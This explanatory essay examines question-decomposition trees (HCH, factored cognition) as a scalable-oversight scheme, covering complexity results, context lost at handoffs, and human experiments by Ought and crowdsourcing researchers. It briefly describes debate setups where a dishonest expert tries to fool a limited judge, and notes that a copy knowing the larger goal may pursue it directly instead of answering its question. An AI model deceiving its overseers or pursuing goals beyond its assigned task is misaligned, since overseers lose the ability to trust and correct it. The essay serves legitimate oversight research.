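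Suppose the two copies sit in separate branches of a tree. Copies in one branch can't see the other branch's list, and the branches communicate only through the root, which reads everything it passes on. The root starts out knowing neither list. For some pairs of lists, the root must read at least 100,000 bits, however many copies work below it. That is more than the highest estimate of what it can read in fifteen minutes, so no scheme for asking questions could make this tree reliable on every pair of lists.

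The result changes if all the copies can consult both lists. The root can then ask 1,000 copies to check 100 addresses each, and other copies can combine their replies. Each reply is a yes or no, and no copy reads much. The theorem doesn't apply here because it is about input that the parties hold separately.

The theorem's lower limit also concerns the worst case. If each list has only 20 addresses, one copy can send its whole list in about 340 bits. Patterns in real lists may also shorten the message, for example if only houses built before a certain year have lead pipes. The theorem therefore shows that a tree must fail when the facts are divided between branches, almost any combination of them could matter, and everything has to pass through one reader. It does not prove that trees in general cannot answer hard questions.

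### How pointers get around the reader

With pointers, the root does not have to read everything that passes through it. Suppose the city's archive contains 1.8 million words, and the ten-year deadline appears in a single clause. The root receives a pointer to the archive and asks a copy to find any deadline in it. That copy gives a tenth of the archive to each of ten others, again as pointers, and they divide their shares in the same way. After three rounds of division, each of 1,000 copies has 1,800 words, which it can read in seven and a half minutes. One finds the clause and sends back a pointer to it. Without reading the clause, the root attaches this pointer to the question about the price of a pipe, and the copy pricing the pipe reads the clause.

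Pointers also help when the two address lists are in separate branches. The root can give a new set of copies pointers to both lists, and these copies can open the lists and compare the addresses a hundred at a time. At least 100,000 bits may still have to move, but no single copy has to read them all.

A copy that forwards text without reading it must decide where to send it using only the label and the answers to its own questions. A pointer makes the text available to other copies, but some copy still has to know what to look for. In the archive example, the root succeeds because it thought to ask about a deadline. If the important clause were about something the root hadn't considered, such as a ban on digging near the hospital, the 1,000 copies might overlook it.

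### What trees can compute in theory

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) studied how much pointers add by treating the tree as a computer. He assumed a person who can reliably solve any problem in the class P and nothing harder. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. He also assumed that the trained model imitates the tree perfectly and that consulting it takes the person no time. He then looked for strategies that would let this person and model correctly solve every problem in some harder class.

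Hubinger's proof for strong HCH uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and changes one symbol at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Each copy carries out one step of the machine and hands the rest of the job to another copy. A copy needs only the rule table, the machine's current state, the symbol under the head, and two pointers to the parts of the tape on the left and right of the head. Each symbol is stored with a pointer to the next one, so the tape can grow to any length without making a copy's job longer. Hubinger concluded that strong HCH can solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some computer program can always settle in finite time.

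In Hubinger's original strategy for weak HCH, a copy had no pointers and had to write out the whole tape in its question. The strategy therefore covered only PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A commenter sketched a better strategy, and Hubinger, who had been working on a similar idea, published a full version in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). In this version, a copy avoids writing out the tape by asking about one square at a time, as in "What symbol was on square j after step i?" A copy can answer this from a few facts about the step before, which it gets by asking similar questions.

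The numbers i and j may be enormous, but they are short to write. If a machine runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, each step can be numbered with only about 1,000 binary digits. This is how weak HCH reaches EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve within 2^(nᵏ) steps, where n is the input's length and k is a fixed number. Short messages can therefore direct a vast computation, provided that the tree can recompute any missing fact whenever a copy needs it.

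Repeating work on that scale takes about 10³⁰ copies at the bottom of the tree for a machine that runs for 100 steps, even if each question leads to only two more. The proofs leave this number out of account because they assume a model that gives the finished tree's answers at once. They also prove only lower bounds on what a tree can do, so the gap between EXP and R reflects the best known strategies and is not a proven measure of what pointers add.

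The assumed person differs from a real one in other ways too. A commenter on Hubinger's earlier post pointed out that people cannot multiply a trillion numbers, a problem in P, but can solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with input length, whereas a copy with fifteen minutes has a fixed limit. Another commenter noted that a problem can be in P even though nobody has found a method for solving it. In Hubinger's strategies, someone has already written the program and each copy only carries out its next step, so the proofs leave out the work of deciding how to split a question such as the one about lead pipes.

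A third objection was that the proofs assume a perfect model. If no physical machine can quickly solve the hardest problems in these classes, no trained system will match that model, and safety arguments that depend on it may not carry over to real systems. Hubinger agreed that they might not, and said developers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. He described his proofs as something like analogies, useful for getting a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory.

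Mistakes also accumulate across steps. If each copy carries out its step correctly 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no error. Repeating each step and taking a majority vote would help with random slips, but not with errors that all the copies share. The same problem arises in debate, a related scheme in which AI systems argue before a human judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such consistent errors as a weak point of debate and looks for rule changes that would partly compensate for them.

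## How context is lost at a handoff

A message can leave out a vital fact even when there is plenty of room for it. Suppose the root copy in the lead-pipe example first learns that the law requires the city to replace each lead pipe all the way to the house, including the part the householder owns. It then asks another copy, "How many lead pipes are there?" That copy checks the water department's records, which cover only the city's side of the property line, and counts 40,000. Another 15,000 houses have copper on the city's side and lead on the householder's. The root copy doesn't learn about these houses, which add $135 million to the true cost at $9,000 each.

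The six words "including the part that householders own" would have prevented this. The root copy could have typed them in nine seconds at 40 words a minute, so bandwidth was not the problem. Context is lost when the sender knows a fact and has room for it but doesn't realise that the reader needs it, whereas a sender with too little bandwidth knows what the reader needs but can't fit it in.

Context can also be lost when an answer is passed back up the tree. The counting copy finds that the records for the oldest streets often don't mention what the pipes are made of, so it guesses from the age of the houses. It thinks the true number could be anywhere from 30,000 to 60,000, but it answers "40,000" because it was asked for a number. The root copy takes this for an exact count and reports a cost of $420 million, although the uncertainty about the records alone means the cost could be anywhere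 from $330 million to $600 million. If it had known about the uncertainty, it could have asked someone to inspect a sample of houses. The counting copy couldn't judge whether the uncertainty was worth mentioning, because nobody had told it what the number was for.

The root copy knew which pipes counted, and only the counting copy knew how the city kept its records, so neither could see the whole gap. Wentworth gave a similar example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law, but neither knows what the other does. He expected an owner with legal expertise to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing at work with product designers who could also write code, though he did not measure the difference.

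### What conversation repairs and writing doesn't

People who talk face to face catch many such gaps within seconds. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain this with the idea of common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. People add to it as they talk by checking that the listener has understood. They move on once both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

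In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She doesn't catch the end and says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that he had not really asked his question until she understood it. Until then he had only presented it, and she still had to give him evidence that she understood, such as a nod, an "uh-huh", steady attention or a fitting reply.

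A copy that sends a written question has only the reply to show whether the question was understood. Sometimes that is enough. Clark and Brennan quote an exchange in which a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish. She knows at once that he has misunderstood. The reply "40,000" is more dangerous because it is a sensible answer both to the question the root copy meant and to the question the other copy understood.

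Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect how people reach understanding. Face-to-face conversation has six of them: people share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive words as the speaker produces them, can signal while the other is talking, and take turns in order. Letters and emails have only the other two, which let the reader reread a message and the writer revise it before sending. In slow media, correcting a misunderstanding takes a reader a lot of effort, so writers try to get the message right beforehand. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that they also put more into each message before checking that the reader has understood.

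Weak HCH allows even less repair than letters do, because each copy ends once it has answered:

| Way of repairing a misunderstanding | Face to face | By letter | In weak HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asker sees a puzzled look and rephrases | Yes | No | No |
| The reader asks what the asker meant | Yes | Yes, slowly | Only in place of an answer |
| The asker corrects the question after sending it | Yes | In another letter | Only by asking a new copy |
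| The reader goes back over the exact words | No | Yes | Yes |

Letter writers may also remember last month's letters, whereas a new copy shares no recent past with the asker. *Seeing eye to eye* (2002) points out that researchers have mostly studied common ground in laboratories, with two people talking face to face, so their findings may not fully apply to trees. Their work explains which repairs a tree lacks, but it doesn't measure how many errors would result from lacking them.

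### Copies share a lifetime but not the last ten minutes

Copies start with far more common ground than ordinary correspondents, because they use words the same way and have the same habits. If the asker leaves something out because she has taken it for granted for years, her copy will take it for granted too. But the copy lacks everything the asker has read and worked out since she started on the question. Shah thought explaining things would be hard even between two copies of himself if only one knew the answer, though much harder between different people.

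Ten minutes ago, the asker knew exactly what her reader knows now, so she can try to imagine how she would have understood the question then. Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford suggests that this is difficult. Newton asked some people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and others to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of the songs, but listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, and they found it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

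The listeners knew "Happy Birthday" and shared the tapper's background, but they lacked one recent fact, which was the song she had in mind. A copy of the tapper would lack it too, although it might do somewhat better by knowing her habits. Written questions carry much more information than knocks, so the 97.5% failure rate can't be applied to them. The tappers' overconfidence is more relevant, because an asker who feels sure that her question is clear has no reason to add six more words.

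Before sending a question, the asker can catch some ambiguities by showing it to a new copy and asking for every way of reading it. The new copy lacks the asker's context, so its readings may well differ on whether pipes on private land count. This check takes one extra sub-question, and it will miss ambiguities that become apparent only when someone opens the records.

### What happens over ten handoffs

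Small losses could become large ones in a deep tree. Suppose each handoff keeps 90% of the context that matters, and each copy can pass on only what reached it. After n handoffs, 0.9ⁿ of that context remains, which is about 35% after ten. If a fact has to travel down ten levels and its consequences back up, there are twenty handoffs and about 12% remains. For 90% to survive ten handoffs, each one would have to keep about 99%.

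These figures assume that each copy retells the story in its own words. A tree can instead attach the original question, word for word, to every question below it, so the wording stays intact at any depth. Sending the same fact by several routes also helps. If five routes each had an independent 35% chance of delivering it, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. But copies of one person tend to overlook the same things, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

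Checking also reduces the loss. If someone catches half of the omissions at each handoff, 95% of the context survives each one, and about 60% survives all ten. The losses may also be harmless. In the shuffling problem described earlier, a copy can answer correctly with no background at all. The copy pricing a pipe needs the ten-year deadline but almost nothing else that the root copy knows.

The calculation can also be too optimistic. If an answer depends on five facts and each independently has a 90% chance of surviving a single handoff, all five survive only 59% of the time. A copy that receives four of the five may produce an answer just as wrong as if it had received none. The share of context that survives is a poor guide to accuracy unless we also know how the answer depends on that context.

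### Handoffs between doctors

Hospital shift changes offer some measured evidence about handoffs between people who share a goal, since the outgoing and incoming doctors both want the patients to recover. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) tested a structured handoff called I-PASS with trainee doctors who treated children at nine hospitals. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

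The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm barely changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat.

Doctors included more of the key information after the change, yet spoken handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4). This suggests that the doctors had already had time to pass on much of what they left out, and that a fixed list helped them notice it.

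The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the changes, so other developments over the same period may have contributed to the drop in errors. The hospitals introduced the list together with training and observation, so its separate effect cannot be determined. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals. The remaining 18.8 errors per 100 admissions don't measure how much context is still lost at handoffs, because medical errors have many other causes.

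A tree could borrow most of this structure. For example, the asker could include a contingency plan, such as "If the records are incomplete, give a range and say why." The final step, in which the receiver repeats the plan back, is harder to borrow. A doctor can immediately correct a colleague who repeats the plan wrongly, but a reader in weak HCH can give only one answer, and repeating anything back would use it up.

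### Abstractions that leak

Even a good template depends on the asker having divided the work sensibly. The engineer who commented under Wentworth's post about teams of ten doubted that anyone can do this reliably, because "all abstractions are leaky". An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use something without knowing its details, and it leaks when one of those details turns out to matter. He argued that team members' understanding of the task therefore needs to overlap heavily, and gave the example of a laser problem best solved by changing the algorithm.

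"The price of replacing one pipe" is an abstraction of this kind. Suppose a contractor charges $9,000 to replace a single pipe, but $6,000 a pipe if he can close a street for a week and replace all its pipes together. The pricing copy correctly answers "$9,000", so the root copy never learns of an option that could save up to $120 million, and the copy estimating disruption never considers closing whole streets. No copy misunderstood its question or gave a wrong answer. The lower price was lost because it depends on how much disruption is allowed, and price and disruption were separate questions.

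In an ordinary meeting, the person who had spoken to the contractor might sit quietly until someone mentioned street closures, then realise that she knew something important. A sceptical comment on factored cognition likens it to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving. The pricing copy no longer exists when street closures come up, so it cannot make that connection.

Yet people do build rockets and tower blocks in separate teams. A contributor to *How to partition teams to move fast?* argues that anyone directing ten or more people needs some way to split up the work. Early SpaceX, for instance, had separate divisions for structures, avionics, propulsion and launch. The aim is to divide the work where the parts affect each other in only a few ways. According to the discussion, splitting up a team makes it much less efficient but lets people work in parallel. That tradeoff suits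 a question-decomposition tree because it has labour to spare.

It is less clear that a copy could find the right places to divide the problem. *The Plan* (2023) briefly retells the same debate, including the objection that narrow connections sound great if you already have a good way to divide the problem. The root copy must choose its questions early, before it knows that the price of a pipe depends on how long a street stays closed. SpaceX's teams also knew that they were building a rocket and could talk to each other when a division turned out badly.

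The management essay *leaky abstractions* argues that a manager can't talk to every member of every team, so she lets one person speak for each. This usually works, which allows the organisation to grow, but it sometimes fails. Whether a question-decomposition tree works therefore depends more on how often context leaks, and whether anyone can notice and repair the leaks, than on whether they occur at all.

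### Follow-up questions

Strong HCH makes misunderstandings easier to repair because the asker can keep talking to the same copy. The counting copy could ask, "Do you want the householders' pipes too?", and continue after a yes while it still remembers the records. Under weak HCH, it could instead give a conditional answer: 40,000 without the householders' pipes and 55,000 with them. This works for one or two ambiguities, but five separate yes-or-no points could produce 32 cases to cover.

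Follow-up questions take up the asker's time. If three copies each send back two questions, and each question takes a minute to read and answer, the asker spends six of her fifteen minutes on them. Sometimes she won't know the answer and will have to pass the question up the tree. A question from the bottom of a ten-level tree may have to be passed all the way up to the root and the reply passed back down, and context can be lost at each step. Every copy along the route also has to remain available.

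More seriously, a copy has to notice that there is something to ask. The counting copy's records looked complete and the answer the root copy received looked reasonable, so neither copy had a reason to follow up. Permission to ask questions helps when a copy already has doubts, but many of the worst losses of context don't raise any.

### Stating the purpose

An asker who says why she wants to know something can help the reader notice a gap in her question that she missed. Suppose the root copy had written, "How many lead pipes are there? I need to estimate what the city must spend to comply with the law." The counting copy might then have looked up the law and found that householders' pipes count. It would also have known that an error of 10,000 pipes matters. People in conversation try to understand each other well enough for their purpose, and a reader who doesn't know the purpose can't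 judge how much understanding is enough.

If every question is 50 words long, a copy ten levels below the root can read all ten questions that led to its own in about two minutes. It would then know how its task fits into the whole, and separate branches would be less likely to interpret the same word differently. But a written statement of purpose can leave something out, and the chain of questions doesn't include what each asker learned.

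Copies that read the whole chain are also no longer working without the big picture, so their success would be weaker evidence for the original idea that small, self-contained questions are enough. A low-bandwidth overseer couldn't read the chain at all. And a copy that knows the larger goal may pursue it directly instead of answering its own question, which would make its answers harder for the asker to use.

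### Longer lifetimes

Giving each copy more time should reduce the number of handoffs between the root and the bottom of the tree, but perhaps by less than one would expect. The earlier tree had 88,573 copies with fifteen minutes each, or about 22,000 hours of work. With an hour each, about 22,000 copies can do the same amount of work. If each copy still asks only three sub-questions, the tree needs almost nine levels below the root instead of ten. With 90% of context surviving each handoff, the share that reaches the bottom rises only from 35% to about 40%.

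The gain is much larger if copies use the extra time to ask more questions. A copy that asks three sub-questions in fifteen minutes could ask twelve in an hour. The tree then needs only four levels below the root to do about the same total work, and about 66% of the context reaches the bottom. The copies would also have more time to understand a problem, which matters because one participant in Ought's relay sometimes needed all ten minutes of a turn to catch up.

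However, after an hour's work the asker also knows much more that her copies don't. She has to choose what to tell them from an hour of reading and thinking instead of a few minutes, and more time has passed since she knew only what they know. Working for longer may therefore mean fewer handoffs but more context to lose at each one, so the 90% figure could fall. If it fell to 77%, the four-level tree would deliver no more context than the original ten-level tree.

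## Experiments in which people solved problems in short shifts

Researchers have tested parts of the idea with groups of people who each work for a few minutes. From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers took ten-minute turns at the same puzzle. Ben Goldhaber led the project with advice from Owain Evans and the rest of the Ought team.

### The relay

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler problems asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. (For the number 5, there are six ways.) The organisers thought one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a typical problem, and they expected the relay to be substantially slower.

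The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and an editor for code. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four of them in 48 hours of work. Some chains came much closer than others:

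| Problem | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved, with each player quickly building on the last one's work |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, but with significant progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Unsolved, with an answer that was off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, with one wrong line of code that nobody fixed |

The chain of 41 players worked for nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. The program kept a list of true-or-false values to record which digits a number had used, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The players made substantial progress on the rest, but the error stayed in the code until the last turn. By then the program was so large and complicated that reading it left little of a player's ten minutes to find a mistake.

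Ought listed writing tests among the habits that seemed to help in the relay. A player who solved a tiny version of the problem by hand and left the answer as a test could have shown later players that the program was wrong. They can run a test without understanding the code, so it takes very little of their ten minutes.

### When players made progress

Players soon began to label their notes without being told to. They put remarks in square brackets and struck through abandoned ideas so that the next person could see what to skip. On some problems the notes still became messy, and later players spent whole turns tidying them and writing out the next steps.

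One participant compared the relay to returning to a project after a break without having kept good notes. He sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but no next step, and reading it took his whole turn. He felt he made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. On a problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could do in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. A decomposition tree needs self-contained questions like this one, and the players had found it without anyone requiring them to split up the work.

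Such steps weren't always available. The same participant noted that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program. A reader suggested telling one in every few players to only organise the notes, and the participant recalled that players had come up with this themselves in at least one document.

A player who tries to get as far as possible in ten minutes may leave the next player worse off than one who makes a small addition and explains it well. According to Ought, people usually needed several attempts to learn to play this second way. Most participants played only a few times, so many left before they had learned it.

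### How people interpreted the result

Before anyone played, Rohin Shah guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone to solve a hard Project Euler problem about cubes. That came to more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He thought the relay might never solve it unless it included an expert who could do the whole thing in ten minutes, though he admitted he might be failing to imagine clever strategies players would develop.

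He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes. But he thought the fifth player might still ignore the first four, work out the answer and explain the method for later players to program. In 2022, he said he would have been significantly more optimistic if each person had had 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems.

John Wentworth's account of the relay is harsher. A participant told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually one person, supposedly usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth concluded that the players had completely failed to split up the problems, as anyone who had worked at a real company would expect.

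He was working from memory, however. He recalled turns of five minutes, though he said he wasn't sure of the figure, and they actually lasted ten. He also thought the experiment had not yet happened in the summer of 2019, but the relay had ended months earlier, so he may have confused it with Ought's later work. His informant's story may be true of some problems, but it doesn't fit Prize Strings, where the players built on each other's work, or the prime-number test.

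Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than one person working alone. They said "probably" because they had not rigorously compared the two. Goldhaber later added that he couldn't tell whether the groups struggled because of the problems, the mix of people or the software. Ought also noticed that some volunteers could not have solved these problems alone with any amount of time, so when a chain failed, splitting the work was not necessarily the cause.

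The volunteers also had little time for each problem. If they had divided their 48 hours equally among the 40 problems, each would have received 72 minutes, less than the 90 minutes that one person might need for the harder ones. Even a relay that lost no time to handoffs would therefore have left some problems unsolved, so four out of 40 is a poor measure of how much time was lost to handoffs.

### How a chain differs from a tree

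Unlike a copy in a tree, every player in the relay saw the original problem and everything earlier players had left. This made context easier to keep, but gave each player more to read as the chain grew. A copy ten levels down a tree can receive a question as short as the root's. A well-run tree would therefore avoid the problem of the participant who spent ten minutes on a ten-page document, provided someone could write the short question.

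The relay also had only one line of work at a time, so when one player introduced a bug, every later player inherited it unless somebody noticed. A tree can have five copies write the same piece of code separately and a sixth compare the results. This would probably have caught the wrong line in the 41-person chain, unless all five copies made the same mistake.

Ought chose the looser format to see what strategies people would invent when they didn't have to use a tree. Goldhaber and Evans accepted that the relay would be less relevant if it turned out that people must split problems into separate questions.

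### Trees of isolated people

At about the same time, Ought was testing question-decomposition trees with people. It used a web application it had built, called Mosaic, which showed each participant a single question on its own page and let them send sub-questions to others. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, about 50 hours of work in total. Six of the sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and six had time limits, usually 90 seconds per page. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, confirmed that they knew the research behind the experiments, so they were better prepared than most strangers.

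A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Each session lasted an hour, so the group finished only a few of the questions it tried. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem.

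Some of the difficulty came from coordinating the work rather than from the reading questions. Ought first planned to have a human manager assign people to pages, but this proved too hard for one person, so a program took over. Participants who didn't need all their budgeted time could give some back or keep trying to improve their answers, and the group never reached a consistent rule for choosing between the two. These problems arose even though all the participants wanted the tree to succeed. Copies of one person would face the same choices, though they might agree sooner.

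The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer letting people think for longer but limiting how much each could read and write, for example to 400 characters (about 70 words). This separates two difficulties that short shifts combine, lack of time and lack of information, since a person with plenty of time may still fail because too little information reaches her.

To save labour, Ought began to use "oracles", participants who had all the background information and unlimited time. An oracle directly answered any sub-question that a tree of participants could clearly have answered, and the others worked on the harder branches. This makes experiments practical, but someone has to judge correctly which branches are easy. The error in the 41-person chain was in a single line, and an oracle who took over that part of the work would have hidden the problem.

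### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and began asking them to judge experts' answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the change partly by the size of the trees, which had to be extremely large for people to produce an answer piece by piece to any task of interesting complexity. Judging also looked easier, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving it. And if an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability out of small questions.

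The other reason was about training. A recording of people splitting up a task shows an AI system one good way to behave, but the system will never imitate it exactly, and the recording doesn't show which departures are harmless. A judge can provide that information by comparing two answers.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of an album. The judge could read no more than 650 characters in total, or about 120 words, which was too few to read the review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer. One was honest and the other was trying to fool the judge, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge decided which answer to trust by the same process. This continued until a judge could decide without asking a question.

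These trees also grew large. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked on one tree for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 separate assignments, and never answered the root question. Ought then had the two experts choose a single path through the tree and concede everything else, so that games would finish.

Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies just by trying to win. They invented some, but many worked only for music reviews or depended on quirks of the rules. Ought decided that a few people needed to concentrate on finding strategies, preferably people with a background in probability and logic. This somewhat weakens the hope that copies left to themselves would work out how to cooperate, though the players were part-time contractors and had an opponent to beat.

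### Checking arguments one step at a time

For its next experiment, Ought (2020) removed the back-and-forth questions. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. She supported the claim with a few smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each step then went to at least four judges, who hadn't read the review and saw only that step. One judge might check whether the smaller claims supported the main claim, while another checked whether two quotations supported a smaller claim.

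The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed. This helps to catch false claims, because one bad step is enough to reject them, but it also makes judges' mistakes more likely to sink true ones. The arguments had about four steps on average. If judges correctly pass each sound step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps is accepted only about 66% of the time.

Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Without any evidence, participants guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, so they couldn't tell true claims from false ones by how they sounded. With the full arguments, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. That is 69% correct overall, compared with about 51% for rejecting every claim.

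The result depends heavily on those settings, which determine how the judges' estimates are combined and how high the combined figure must be for a step to pass. Ought chose them after seeing the data. With other reasonable settings, accuracy fell to 59% or 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes in how their estimates were combined could reverse the outcome. A shorter version of each argument, with quotations but no smaller claims, scored 65% at its own best settings, and Ought could not show that the longer version was better. The experiment doesn't settle whether adding levels helps, which is the central question for a tree.

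The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seems to fit. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that they were immature adults, because one was a college graduate and other remarks also suggested this. But the second expert could quote only 200 characters, and the evidence was scattered over a review of up to 5,000, so no short extract could correct the false impression.

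True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer can show that he likes a film by describing several scenes warmly, without saying so in a sentence that an expert could quote. Ought hoped that larger trees would handle such cases by allowing argument about one passage at a time. That would work if one copy could describe a passage's effect accurately enough for the next copy to use the description instead of the passage.

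Ought listed several reasons for caution. Its staff, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they had instructions to pick claims that suited the method. Some judges also saw more than one step of the same argument. Ought asked judges to report when this had influenced them and discarded those judgments, but it could not be sure it had caught every case.

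Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and then built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Wei Dai later commented on Evans's announcement of the results that they didn't seem conclusive. He asked what had happened to the project and what that implied for proposals to align AI this way.

### Crowd workers and jobs that split well

Researchers in another field had already been splitting up work for years. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, people do tasks that take seconds or minutes for a few cents each. In 2011, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system called CrowdForge to combine such tasks into larger jobs. For an encyclopedia article, for example, one worker wrote an outline, several others each supplied one fact for a section, and another turned those facts into a paragraph. The system then combined the paragraphs.

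Groups of workers produced five articles about New York City, each through about 36 small tasks and at a total cost of $3.26. Eight workers each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05. Fifteen other workers rated each article on a scale from 1 to 5. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, while an article on the city from the Simple English Wikipedia scored 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality and were much longer, at 658 words compared with 393.

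This is a rare case in which many people with narrow tasks did better than one person with the whole job. But a section on the city's history can be written with little knowledge of the section on its subway, so nearly all the coordination was in the outline. One bad outline made the rest of its article worse. The individual writers may have stopped early because $3.05 was poor pay for a whole article, whereas a copy that wanted a good article would keep going. Some of the group's advantage may therefore come from effort, and a tree of equally diligent copies wouldn't have that part of the advantage.

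### Passing the big picture back down

Other jobs can't be done well by people who see only a small piece. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) uses a short detective story in which two police officers disagree about whether a man they left in a fire was already dead. One officer thought the man's skin was warm, and the other thought it was cold. Early in the story, the first officer puts out a burning man by rolling him in the snow and patting snow on him. Out of context, this looks like first aid. By the end, it explains the disagreement, because the snow had made the officer's hands so cold that a dead man's skin felt warm to him.

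Verroios and Bernstein asked workers to rate the importance of each of 29 passages from a story. In the first phase, workers summarised four passages each, and others voted for the best summaries and combined them three at a time, repeating the process until they had a summary of the whole story. In the second phase, before rating a passage, a worker read the summary of the story and then the summaries of smaller and smaller parts that contained the passage. The researchers repeated the test with a 104-minute film divided into 30 scenes.

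They compared these ratings with those of four experienced reviewers who had read or watched everything. For the film, workers who saw only four scenes did badly. Short lists of the most important scenes produced with the tree of summaries contained three to four times as many correct scenes as theirs. On the top six scenes, the tree's results did not differ significantly from those of workers who had watched the whole film. For the story, the tree's results were about 50% better than those of the isolated workers, but people who had read everything did significantly better than the tree on the top six passages. In one set of ratings, the tree's five most important passages included the scene in the snow.

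On the film, workers did much worse when they saw only the summary of the whole film than with the full method, which also passed the intermediate summaries back down to them. On the short story, the overall summary was nearly enough, because it had room for almost every important event.

A question-decomposition tree could do the same thing. The root would ask for summaries first, then ask a second round of questions with those summaries attached. Even weak HCH allows this, because it needs only new questions to new copies. Verroios and Bernstein calculated that the method takes only about three times the total effort of a single pass through the pieces, however long the text is. For the film, it cost $210, compared with $80 for having people watch all of it. The method makes sense only when the material is too long for one person, which is the situation trees are meant for.

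The researchers helped the workers by giving them a list of names to use, so that they wouldn't call one character by several names. The workers also rated passages against a plot that was easy to summarise. The test didn't require any worker to discover that the whole job had been set up wrongly.

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied work in which people often discover things that a plan hadn't allowed for. They followed 22 workers in six online teams, each of which had to build a web application by following a plan that divided the job into steps. The plans helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing course when they made such discoveries. Retelny and colleagues suggested that this may be a basic limit on what fixed plans can achieve.

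A tree is more flexible than that, because each copy can change the questions it asks as the answers come in. But it can't change the questions asked above it. If a copy finds a flaw in the overall plan, it can only mention the flaw in its answer and rely on every reader above it to recognise that the flaw matters and pass it on.

### From different people to copies of one person

Many of these failures come from differences between people, and copies of one person wouldn't have them. In the relay, players varied greatly in skill and couldn't trust a stranger's code. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) cites estimates that about 30% of crowd workers' output is low quality, and that small changes in the instructions affect what they do. A tree could use copies of one capable, careful person in every position, all with the same long manual. So a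 success with crowd workers is better evidence about copies than a failure is.

Differences between participants can also help. Ought reduced errors by giving the same step to several judges, and Context Trees had four workers at every point and let others vote. Copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes, so an experiment with a varied group can make voting look more useful than it would be in a tree of such copies.

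Unlike these volunteers, the copies in a trained system would also be learned imitations, which could make mistakes that the person they imitate never would. Experiments with people cannot measure how often that happens.

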